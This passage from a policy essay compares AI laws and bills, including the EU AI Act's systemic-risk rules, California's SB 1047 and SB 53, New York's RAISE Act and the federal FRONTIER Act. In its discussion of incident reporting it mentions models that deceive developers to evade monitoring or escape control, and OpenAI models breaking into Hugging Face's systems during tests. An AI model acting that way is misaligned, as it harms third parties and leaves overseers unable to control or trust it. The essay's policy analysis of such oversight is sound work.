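| Unacceptable | Social scoring, emotion recognition in workplaces and schools | Bans nine practices |
| High | Software that sorts job applications, marks exams or scores borrowers | Requires good data, documentation, human oversight and robustness |
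| Limited | Chatbots, deepfakes | Requires companies to tell people that they are dealing with AI |
| Minimal or none | Most AI systems | Sets no special rules |

The high-risk classification does not depend on how capable the underlying model is. A recruitment tool built on a small, free model is high-risk, while a story-writing app built on the best model available is not.

The Act's newest ban, which has applied since 2 December 2026, also takes account of safeguards. It prohibits AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which added the ban, a provider breaks it if the system is intended to make such images, or if they are a foreseeable and reproducible result and the provider has no reasonable and adequate safeguards against them. The same image generator may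 therefore be lawful with filters and unlawful without them. The regulation's preamble adds that the ban should not stop companies from developing the underlying technical capability, as the unsigned paper in the German lobby register had called for.

The ban is harder to apply to open-weight models. Under the preamble, safeguards should withstand foreseeable attempts to bypass them "without significant technical modification". Retraining a downloaded model until it stops refusing probably counts as a significant modification, so a developer might comply with the ban even if users later remove the safeguards.

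### How a model enters the top class

The Act places some duties on providers of every general-purpose model and more on providers of models with "systemic risk". It defines systemic risk as large-scale risk specific to high-impact capabilities, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models.

As adopted, Article 51 provides two ways to classify a general-purpose AI model as one with systemic risk. The first is that the model has high-impact capabilities, which the Act presumes if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. The second is that the Commission decides the model has equivalent capabilities "or an impact" equivalent to them, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientific experts.

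Article 52 sets out the procedure:

1. The developer notifies the Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition, or of learning that the model will meet it.
2. The developer may argue in the notification that the model poses no systemic risk after all.
3. The Commission accepts or rejects the argument.
4. If the developer fails to notify, the Commission can designate the model once it finds out.

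A developer can calculate the compute for a planned training run, so the duty to notify may begin before the model exists. The developer also bears the burden of proof, since a model above the threshold stays in the top class unless the developer successfully argues that it does not belong there.

When the Commission designates a model as posing systemic risk, it must consider the criteria in Annex XIII. Most concern the model itself, such as its parameter count, training data, compute and benchmark results. But *Navigating Generative AI Under the European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a guide for lawyers, notes that the list also includes the model's reach in the EU market. The Annex presumes a high impact once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to the model, and it also counts registered end users. Both criteria measure exposure, so a model trained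 with 3 × 10^24 FLOP, less than a third of the compute threshold, could be designated because half of Europe's firms depend on it.

A model's exposure can put it in the Act's top class, but a developer apparently cannot use low exposure to get it out. To contest this classification, the developer can rely on the model's "specific characteristics", which might be read to include a small number of users. But *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) reports that the Commission's guidelines require the argument to rest on the model's capabilities. Suppose a developer trains a model with 2 × 10^25 FLOP and offers it only to 50 vetted hospitals. Under the guidelines, the small number of users would not help the developer's case. A pesticide maker, by contrast, can escape the EU's ban on endocrine disruptors by showing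 that exposure is negligible.

In this respect the AI Act's trigger is more strictly hazard-based than the pesticide rule, for good reasons. A model's exposure can rise overnight if someone steals it or its developer changes business plans. Classification is also much milder than a ban, since the hospitals can keep using the model while its developer carries out the extra duties.

### What the developer must do

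Article 53 requires developers of all general-purpose models to document their models, give information to companies that build on them, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training content. Article 54 requires developers outside the EU to appoint a representative there.

Article 55 adds duties for developers of models with systemic risk, who must evaluate their models, mitigate risks, report incidents and maintain security. They must also attack their own models to find weaknesses and send the incident reports to the Commission, according to The Star's *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply* (2025). Capability triggers these duties, but they are largely about risk. Evaluations can show what a model can do, while incident reports describe actual harm and protection against theft limits exposure.

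The Act gives little detail on how to carry out these duties, so independent experts drew up a Code of Practice with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Developers may show compliance in other ways, but most relevant developers have signed the code, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*. According to the 2026 regulation, codes of this kind have limited legal effect, and signing one creates no presumption of compliance with the Act.

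Under the safety chapter, developers should assess a model's capabilities, its propensities and the conditions in which people use it. *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2026) quotes parts of the chapter. A signatory's report must describe how people have used the model and are expected to use it, including any use in developing or overseeing other models. It must also explain how the available versions differ in their risks and safeguards. The chapter includes a model's ability to automate AI research among the sources of systemic risk.

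The Code also covers the company itself. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that a signatory must assign four responsibilities: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance. The people responsible must have enough staff, money, information and computing power. These requirements address a real weakness. One OpenAI team noticed warning signs before the attack on Hugging Face, but the company failed to act on them, and no capability test would have corrected that failure.

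### Ebers and the fixed lists

Ebers objects that the Act is not truly risk-based because it fixes its categories in advance. This is largely right as a description of the triggers. Officials treat a recruitment tool as high-risk without first estimating how many applicants it will wrongly reject. The list covers carefully built tools along with carelessly built ones, and it misses any dangerous use that legislators did not think of. In chemicals law terms, this is a generic risk approach, because legislators presumed that software that helps decide who gets a job or a loan would affect many people and could do serious harm.

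It is unclear whether a law that assessed every system separately would be better. It would need an estimate of harm for each system, and Anterola and colleagues' calculation for cyberattacks shows how unreliable such estimates can be. Employers would also have trouble knowing which rules applied to them before they bought a tool. A fixed list is a reasonable way to decide who must carry out an assessment, provided the assessment examines how the system is actually used.

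The Commission can also amend the high-risk uses and the compute threshold without a new law, so the lists are less fixed than the objection implies. In 2026 legislators accepted that one high-risk category, AI "safety components" of products, was too broad. They limited it to components whose intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, which excludes software that only adds convenience or efficiency. In the preamble they justified the change by the Act's risk-based approach, conceding part of Ebers's point. But the provider determines the intended purpose, so a company may be tempted to describe a safety function as a convenience.

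### Too many models above the line

The compute threshold of 10^25 FLOP dates from 2023, when very few models came near it. Two summaries of data from the research group Epoch AI give very different counts of the models now above it. Tech Jack Solutions reported 12 "notable" models in April 2026, but a month later its *Epoch AI May 7 Data* (2026) reported more than 30. The difference is probably too large to be a month's growth, so the two figures may come from different lists. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that observers expected tens of models to pass the threshold in the coming months.

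Because of this growth, the presumption can now cover models that don't meet the definition behind it. A model trained in 2026 with just over 10^25 FLOP may be far behind the most advanced models. Its developer can use the test results to contest the classification, and should often succeed. But each case takes work from the developer and the Commission, and the model remains in the top class if the evidence is unclear.

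France, Germany and independent experts had asked for a revision by July 2025, and Bertuzzi reported that the Commission planned to brief member states that September. In February 2026, LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) described an internal note that listed a review of the compute threshold among the year's priorities. By April the Commission had not committed to a change. The July amendments kept the Commission's power to change the threshold, though Parliament or the Council can block the new figure, normally within three months. The Commission has apparently not used that power, and the threshold still appears to be 10^25 FLOP as of December 2026.

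Raising the threshold would be sensible if the Commission also looked for dangerous models below it. But the same internal note listed work on the criteria for systemic risk among the tasks to set aside. The Commission can still designate models under the current Annex XIII. If it raises the threshold without improving the criteria, though, it will free many ordinary models from the extra duties without doing anything new about capable small ones.

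### Models that stay inside the company

The rules for models generally apply once a developer places a model on the EU market, so it is unclear whether they cover models that only the developer's staff use. These are often the developer's best models. Pistillo notes that OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it, and cites METR's estimate that in early 2026 internal models were about two months ahead of public ones.

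Pistillo's main argument for including internal models has three steps. A company seldom uses a model without the tools and permissions it needs to do useful work, and together these make up an AI system. The company puts that system into service when its staff start using it. According to Recital 97, part of the Act's preamble, a model counts as placed on the market once the developer builds it into its own system and puts that system into service.

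The recital makes an exception for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. But the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) says this exception does not cover models with systemic risk. If so, the most capable internal models are subject to the Act, while weaker ones may be exempt. Pistillo also considers a simpler argument, that a company places a model on the market merely by using it in its own business, but admits this stretches the ordinary meaning of "places on the market".

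The Act also exempts models that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research and development, as well as research, testing or development before a model reaches the market or enters service. Pistillo reads the scientific exception narrowly because the preamble treats product-oriented research separately, and compares it with REACH, the EU's chemicals law, which makes a similar distinction. REACH counts work as scientific research only if it takes place under controlled conditions and uses less than a tonne of the substance a year, so its exception depends partly on exposure. The AI Act's exception for testing also depends partly on exposure, since it does not cover tests in real-world conditions, but the Act sets no standard for how well a developer must isolate a laboratory test.

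This matters because the main model in the attack on Hugging Face was for internal use only. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, argues that companies cannot assume the Act ignores models they never release. That is good advice for a company whose engineers use a model every day. The Act less clearly covered OpenAI's tests, because its exception for testing may apply if the model had not yet entered service. The exception does not extend to tests in real-world conditions, but OpenAI's tests may not count as such because the company meant to run them in isolation, even though the models reached another company's systems. Pistillo finds it unclear what use "in the Union" means, so the Act may also not cover a model that only staff in California can use.

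On the best available reading, the Act covers most everyday internal use of advanced models but may not cover a dangerous test run before that use begins. Legislators could close this gap by exempting tests only if they are adequately isolated, much as REACH requires controlled conditions.

### Powers, requests and staff

Developers have had to follow the rules for models since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. The AI Office, the Commission's department for AI, can now demand documents, evaluate models, order corrective measures, require a developer to take a model off the market and impose fines (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

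The powers took effect a few weeks after the attack on Hugging Face. Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's lead negotiators on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of the attack from a company's blog post and urged the AI Office to be more active.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers, reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office also asked developers of models with systemic risk about their duties under Article 55. Mätzler contrasts the requests with the cooperative supervision of the previous year. A request for information is only the start of an investigation. The office has also opened channels for complaints from the public, whistleblowers and companies that build on others' models. These complaints could reveal problems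 that a developer has not reported.

The 2026 amendments also add to the office's workload by making it the sole supervisor of most AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying model, as OpenAI did with ChatGPT. The office supervises AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines as well. For all these systems, it can inspect business premises and impose daily penalties of up to 5 per cent of average daily turnover. The same officials can therefore apply both tests, examining a model's capabilities and the product in which people use it.

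It is unclear whether the AI Office has enough people to do this. The preamble to the amendments says that the Commission "should allocate adequate human, financial and technical resources", including enough permanent staff with technical expertise, but it gives no number and leaves funding to the ordinary budget process. A developer may have hundreds of specialists who understand its models, so a few good evaluators at the office could make more difference than a higher maximum fine.

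### Why the capability rules came before the high-risk rules

The 2026 amendments postponed the main rules on uses. The rules for high-risk uses such as hiring moved from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for high-risk products moved from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* (2026) confirms that the amendments did not postpone the duties for general-purpose models.

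| Rule | What it tests | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| First eight bans | Use | February 2025 |
| Duties for general-purpose models | Generality, and capability for the top class | August 2025, enforceable from August 2026 |
| Transparency duties | Use | August 2026, with four more months for some existing systems |
| Ban on sexual images made without consent | Use and safeguards | December 2026 |
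| High-risk uses, such as hiring | Use | December 2027 |
| High-risk products, such as surgical robots | Use | August 2028 |

The test of use took effect first, through a short list of bans. But among the rules that require companies to assess and control risks, the capability test has applied since August 2025, more than two years before the equivalent rules for hiring tools.

The EU applied the rules for models first for mostly administrative reasons. These rules cover few developers and have a single regulator, and the Code of Practice was ready a few weeks before the duties began. A developer can also tell from its own records whether it has passed 10^25 FLOP. The high-risk rules affect far more companies and depend on technical standards and national authorities, and both were late. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight of the 27 member states had reportedly told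 the Commission which authority would be their point of contact. Because the EU started with the rules that needed the fewest new institutions, the order provides little evidence about which test identifies danger better.

Some products will remain outside the high-risk rules even after the new dates. The rules will cover systems already on the market by then only if their design changes significantly. Providers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. But a private employer could use a recruitment tool first sold in November 2027 for years without the high-risk rules applying to it, though laws against discrimination in hiring still would.

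## What the United States and other countries have adopted

The United States has no federal counterpart to the EU's AI Act. Its first laws on advanced models came from the states, beginning with California, where a stricter bill, SB 1047, had failed in 2024.

### SB 1047 and its veto

SB 1047 would have covered any model that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train. The bill would have required the developer to write a safety plan, protect the model against theft and hire independent auditors. The developer would also have needed to be able to turn off the models it controlled, as the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) explains. Companies that rented out large computer clusters would have had to check who their customers were, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection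 Committee.

Under the bill's main restriction, a developer could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass deaths from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The European Audiovisual Observatory reports that the bill passed the Assembly by 48 votes to 16 and the Senate by 30 to 9.

Governor Newsom vetoed the bill a month later. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that the trigger was too narrow in one respect and too broad in another. He argued that small, specialised models might be as dangerous as the large ones the bill covered, so it could give the public a false sense of security. He also objected that the bill applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system, regardless of whether the system worked in high-risk environments, made critical decisions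 or used sensitive data.

The first objection is sound, as the protein-design model ESM3 shows. But it concerns capability, and addressing it would mean testing more models for dangerous abilities, which would broaden the bill.

The second objection is correct about the trigger but does not account for the restriction, which applied to releases that posed an unreasonable risk. Whether a release posed such a risk could depend on who would have access and what safeguards the developer had added. The duties also applied to the model as a whole, so individual uses, such as writing a letter, did not require anything more from the developer.

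Rules limited to high-risk settings are also poorly suited to the harms SB 1047 addressed. Someone planning a biological attack can question an ordinary chatbot at home, where a rule for hospitals, banks and power stations would not apply. Newsom's objection would have been much stronger against a bill about biased hiring or bad medical advice.

Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, replied in a statement from his office that the veto left developers with no binding restrictions, because voluntary commitments are unenforceable. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, thought the duties were milder than Newsom implied and mostly required developers to have, publish and follow a safety policy. That describes much of the bill but understates its ban on unreasonably risky releases.

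### California's second attempt

Exactly a year after the veto, Newsom signed another of Wiener's bills, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025). Like the vetoed bill, it applies to general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations, whether or not they are used in high-risk settings. Newsom therefore can't have thought that disregarding the setting was enough to justify a veto. The two bills differ far more in the duties they impose than in which models they cover. The legislature also conceded his other objection, noting in the law that smaller companies' models may one day pose catastrophic risks and that California may then need more legislation.

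SB 53 has two tiers. Every developer above the compute threshold must publish basic information about each new model and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. Developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year must also publish and follow a framework that explains how they test for dangerous capabilities and what they do about them. They must summarise their risk assessments when they release a model, and regularly send the state a summary of any assessment of the risks from their internal use of models.

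This law does not let the state block a release. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, including when a company breaks its own framework. A company that promises little in its framework can therefore comply easily.

An earlier version of SB 53 was stricter. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, legislators dropped independent audits, which would have started in 2030, and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that wants stronger rules, complains in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the state will have to rely on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions to find violations.

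The law helps whistleblowers considerably. If an employee shows that reporting a danger probably contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. But this protection covers only staff responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical incidents. An engineer on another team who notices a problem has to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

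California will publish its first summary of reported incidents in 2027. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* quotes Newsom's description of the law as a blueprint for other states.

### What counts as a catastrophe

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escaping its developer's or user's control, or carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight.

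The definition covers only harm from a "single incident," so it would exclude ten thousand separate frauds that cost $1 million each, even though they would do $10 billion of damage in total. It may also exclude a cyberattack in which a criminal directs a model, because a human is overseeing the model.

The definition includes a test of marginal risk, which excludes information that people can already get in a similar form from a source other than a general-purpose model. A developer therefore can't excuse its model because a rival's chatbot gives the same answer. This prevents risk from building up gradually as each new model is compared with earlier ones.

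The rules on reporting incidents are narrower still. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control over a model must be reported only if it results in death or injury. If a model deceives its developer to evade monitoring, this must be reported even if no one is hurt, but only if it shows a materially greater catastrophic risk and happened outside a test designed to elicit it. OpenAI might have had to report the attack on Hugging Face because of such deception, but probably not because of the break-in alone.

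### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. Like SB 1047, that version prohibited large developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, which it defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion of damage. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December, after legislators agreed to amend it.

The amendments removed the prohibition and brought the Act close to SB 53, with the same thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue and a similar definition of catastrophic risk. New York still requires more in some respects. Developers must report incidents within 72 hours, a new office in the state's financial regulator will oversee developers, and penalties can reach $3 million for repeat violations. The Act applies from January 2027.

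California and New York each started with a bill that could have stopped a dangerous release and ended with a law on advanced models that requires disclosure. Disclosure was easier to pass, and it produces data that a later law could use. However, if a developer reports that its model is dangerous, neither law lets officials keep it off the market. Illinois also passed a frontier model safety bill in 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

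### Voluntary testing by the federal government

The Trump administration at first opposed most state AI laws. In December 2025 the president ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge those laws in court. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock 2026) describes a remarkable change after April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos and its hacking ability.

In early June, Trump signed an executive order that set up voluntary federal agency reviews of new frontier models, Mollenkamp reports. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) gives the order's title as "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security".

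The arrangements were less voluntary in practice. Americans for Responsible Innovation say that in June the administration effectively restricted the deployment of Anthropic's Mythos-class models and asked OpenAI to withhold GPT-5.6 temporarily. They call this a de facto licensing scheme, which fairly describes the effect, but a licensing law would also state what a developer has to prove and how it can appeal. An informal request does neither, so it is hard to tell whether officials objected to the models' abilities or to the planned release.

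### The FRONTIER Act

The main House bill began as a 269-page draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published in June. On 23 July they introduced its rules for advanced models separately, as H.R. 9925. That bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), uses training compute and company size rather than risk to decide which duties apply, although the Office of Representative Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) calls it "risk-based".

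| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report with each release; report incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | Also has over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years | Register; publish and follow a safety framework; pay for a yearly audit |
| Very large | Also has over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years | Hire a licensed verifier to judge whether its precautions are adequate, at least every six months |

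These tiers don't match California's. A developer with $400 million in revenue last year and $2 billion in AI spending over three years would be "large" under the federal bill but not in California. One with $600 million in revenue and $300 million in spending would be large only in California. A start-up that spent $5 billion but had nothing to sell would fall outside the upper tiers of both, however capable its internal models were.

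The bill would let the Commerce Department raise the thresholds but not lower them. The department would have to set them to cover the developers whose activities present catastrophic risk, but it could not add a small, dangerous model. Newsom identified the same weakness in SB 1047, and the bill would make it harder to correct.

Exposure matters once the rules apply to a model. Publishing the model's weights or letting customers fine-tune it can count as a "substantial modification", which requires a new public report even if the model hasn't changed. The verifiers must also examine the risks from internal use.

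The bill is stricter than SB 53 about incidents. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* points out that three of its four kinds of critical incident require no harm. Any theft of weights or loss of control counts. OpenAI linked its models to the attack on Hugging Face on 20 July, so if the attack was a loss of control, the company would have had until 23 July to report it. But the bill doesn't define loss of control, and a developer might argue that it still had control of a model it could switch off.

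*OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* described a July bill as covering only incidents outside structured testing. If that is the bill discussed here, its text is broader than described, because the exclusion for tests applies only to deception.

The definition of catastrophe also includes help with cyberweapons, which SB 53 leaves out. But it counts only assistance "that is not publicly available", without ruling out other AI models as public sources. A developer could therefore argue that its model's assistance doesn't count because a downloadable model already offers the same help. The baseline would then shift as public models improve, a problem California's wording avoids.

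### Benefits against catastrophes

The verifiers would have to judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering how likely and how large each is. The old American chemicals law similarly required the EPA to weigh a substance's benefits before calling its risk unreasonable.

Popular models could pass this test too easily. Suppose that a model brings $50 billion of benefits a year and has a 1 per cent yearly chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster. The expected loss is

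0.01 × $1 trillion = $10 billion

The model passes, although many people would find a 1 per cent chance of such a disaster intolerable. Suppose a $100 million safeguard would halve that chance. It would save $5 billion a year in expected losses, fifty times its cost, but the model would pass without it. A better test would also cover whether further precautions were worth their cost.

Even this standard binds developers only loosely. A very large developer must answer the verifier's recommendations within 14 days, and the verifier then gives an opinion on the answer. The bill sets penalties for failing to hire a verifier, give it access or reply to it, but none specifically for rejecting its advice. The Commerce Department's regulations might add a duty to follow that advice.

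Americans for Responsible Innovation complain that no law or proposal requires a developer's safety practices to adequately address the risks. The FRONTIER Act comes close, because it would at least require someone outside the company to say whether the practices are adequate.

The verifiers would need a federal licence and would have to show that they were independent of the AI industry. They could lose it if models they had verified turned out to be inadequately protected and they had not given warning. But the developer would still choose and pay its verifier, and victims of a catastrophe could sue the verifier only for wilful misconduct that caused death or serious physical injury.

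### An order to stop

The bill's strongest power is an emergency order that would let the secretary of commerce suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk".

1. The secretary issues a provisional order, after a warning and a chance to fix the problem unless there is no time. It lasts up to 45 days.
2. The developer has ten days to ask for a hearing, where the secretary must show that adequate evidence supports the order.
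3. The secretary can then issue a final order for 90 days, and renew it only after making a new finding on the current facts.
4. The developer can challenge a final order in a federal court in Washington.

The government would bear the burden of proof at the hearing, but in court the developer would have to show that the final order was arbitrary, an abuse of discretion or otherwise unlawful. Whenever an order expired, the default would again favour the developer. Violations could cost up to $10 million a day, and anyone who wilfully broke an order could go to prison for up to ten years.

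An order could apply only to certain users, purposes or means of access, or only while certain safeguards are missing. For example, the secretary could stop a company from publishing a model's weights but let vetted hospitals keep using the model. This provision combines capability and exposure more carefully than any other in the bill. Orders would normally also cover modified copies of a model and later models trained largely on its outputs, so a developer couldn't avoid an order through minor fine-tuning.

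The word "imminent" may limit the power less than it seems to. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one, and a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of disaster. Read literally, this could cover a small risk that exists today, even if the disaster might be years away. Courts might well read the power more narrowly, but Congress could prevent the argument by requiring evidence that the harm itself is near.

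Emergency orders would also be the only way for federal officials, including the president, to restrict a model on this ground. This would replace informal requests like those in June with a written procedure. Officials might still be able to use other legal powers if they cited a lesser or more distant danger.

### What would be left to the states

The June draft would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The law firm DLA Piper warned in *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) that the override could displace all three state laws on frontier developers. Bullock considered the draft the best federal framework yet proposed, but thought that, as written, its broad override made it worse than having no framework.

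The July bill covers a narrower subject, but its override of state law has no end date. States could not impose "new substantive obligations" on developers concerning disclosure, outside audits or incident reports about catastrophic risk. It is unclear whether the word "new" leaves existing obligations, such as those in SB 53, in force. States could still regulate how businesses and individuals use AI, protect children, and apply general laws, such as those on fraud and privacy.

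In effect, the bill would leave most rules about dangerous capability to the federal government and most rules about use to the states. But its override of state rules on disclosure, audits and incident reports would not clearly cover a law that simply prohibited unreasonably dangerous releases, as SB 1047 would have. California might therefore lose its mild law but still be able to pass a severe one, though a court could read the override more broadly.

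Congress has not passed the bill, which was referred to two House committees on the day it was introduced (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). As of mid-September, none of the 11 AI bills approved in committee over the summer had reached the House floor (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). Any bill that doesn't pass before the new Congress meets in January 2027 will have to be reintroduced. Democrats will then control both chambers, according to Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (*What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, 2026).

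### The Senate talks

John Thune, the Senate majority leader, and Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, have been negotiating an AI bill with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarises a Reuters report of 11 September, which was based on two Senate aides, a lobbyist and another person familiar with the talks. The bill's text had not appeared by then.

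Senators were considering a *duty of care*, which would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. The government could also block the release of some models it judged unsafe, and developers could challenge those decisions in court. The rules would apply to the most capable models and would override state AI laws.

A duty of care would fill the largest gap in the FRONTIER Act, because a company could breach that duty by taking poor precautions even if it had published all the right documents. The main dispute was over who would run the safety tests. A government that relied entirely on the developer's results would seldom have grounds to use its power to block releases. Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts to verify and test their models.

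### Colorado and laws on use

Colorado took the opposite approach in 2024 with a law that regulates high-risk uses of AI, regardless of the model's size or general ability. It applies to systems that make, or play a substantial part in, "consequential" decisions on matters such as jobs, loans, housing, insurance and health care. Developers and users of these systems must take reasonable care to protect people from discrimination. An employer that uses one must assess its effects, tell applicants about it and let rejected applicants appeal.

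Colorado's law would cover the biased recruitment tool described earlier, which SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act would miss. It would not address a model that helps someone attack a power grid. The Colorado and California laws therefore complement each other, though people often present them as rival approaches.

Colorado's law has met resistance because it affects so many businesses. Legislators postponed its start from February to 30 June 2026 while they argued over how to narrow it, and Trump singled it out for criticism in his December 2025 order. The FRONTIER Act would probably not affect such a law, because the Colorado law concerns discrimination rather than catastrophic risk.

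### Britain and Asia

Britain has no general AI statute. In a 2023 white paper, the government asked existing regulators to apply five principles, including safety and fairness, within their own fields. It argued that a chatbot for an online clothes shop should not face the same rules as a similar one used in medical diagnosis. This approach works well for such cases, but no sector regulator is responsible for a model that its developer is still testing. The UK AI Security Institute tests advanced models but depends on developers' cooperation. In 2024, the government promised binding rules for the most powerful models, but it has not yet passed any.

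China's main rules on generative AI, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in China. Companies that develop or use a model without offering it to the public are exempt. Providers must use lawful training data and prevent prohibited content, and a service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people needs a security assessment and registration. The rules therefore depend mostly on public exposure. The reason is political, since a chatbot with millions of users worries the authorities more than a stronger model in a laboratory. The rules would not have covered the break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models during tests.

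South Korea's AI law, which took effect in January 2026, regulates by both deployment risk and capability. It sets duties for high-impact uses such as hiring and lending, and separate safety duties for systems trained with at least 10^26 operations. Japan's 2025 law mostly promotes AI and contains no penalties for companies.

### The laws and bills compared

| Law or proposal | Status | What triggers it | What the company must show or do | What restriction can follow |
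|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, top class of models | In force | High-impact capabilities, presumed above 10^25 FLOP | Evaluate the model and mitigate systemic risks | Corrective measures, removal from the market, fines |
| SB 1047, California | Vetoed in 2024 | 10^26 operations and $100 million in training cost | Take precautions against critical harm | No release if the risk is unreasonable |
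| SB 53, California | In force | 10^26 operations; more duties above $500 million in revenue | Disclose its safety practices, follow them and report incidents | Fines only |
| RAISE Act, New York | Signed; applies from January 2027 | Much the same as SB 53 | Much the same, with faster incident reports | Fines only |
| FRONTIER Act | House bill | 10^26 operations; more duties with revenue and spending | Disclose, report and undergo audits; the largest also need a verifier's judgement | Fines; temporary orders if the government finds an imminent catastrophic risk |
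| Senate proposal | Under negotiation | The most advanced capabilities | Design products to prevent catastrophic risks | Government could block a release |
| Colorado's AI law, as passed in 2024 | Start postponed to June 2026 | Use in consequential decisions | Take reasonable care against discrimination | Penalties and court orders |
| Britain's approach | Policy, applied through existing laws | Use in a regulated field | Whatever that field's law requires | The sector regulator's usual powers |
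| China's generative AI rules | In force | A service offered to the public | Lawful data and content; a security assessment for influential services | Suspension of the service, penalties |
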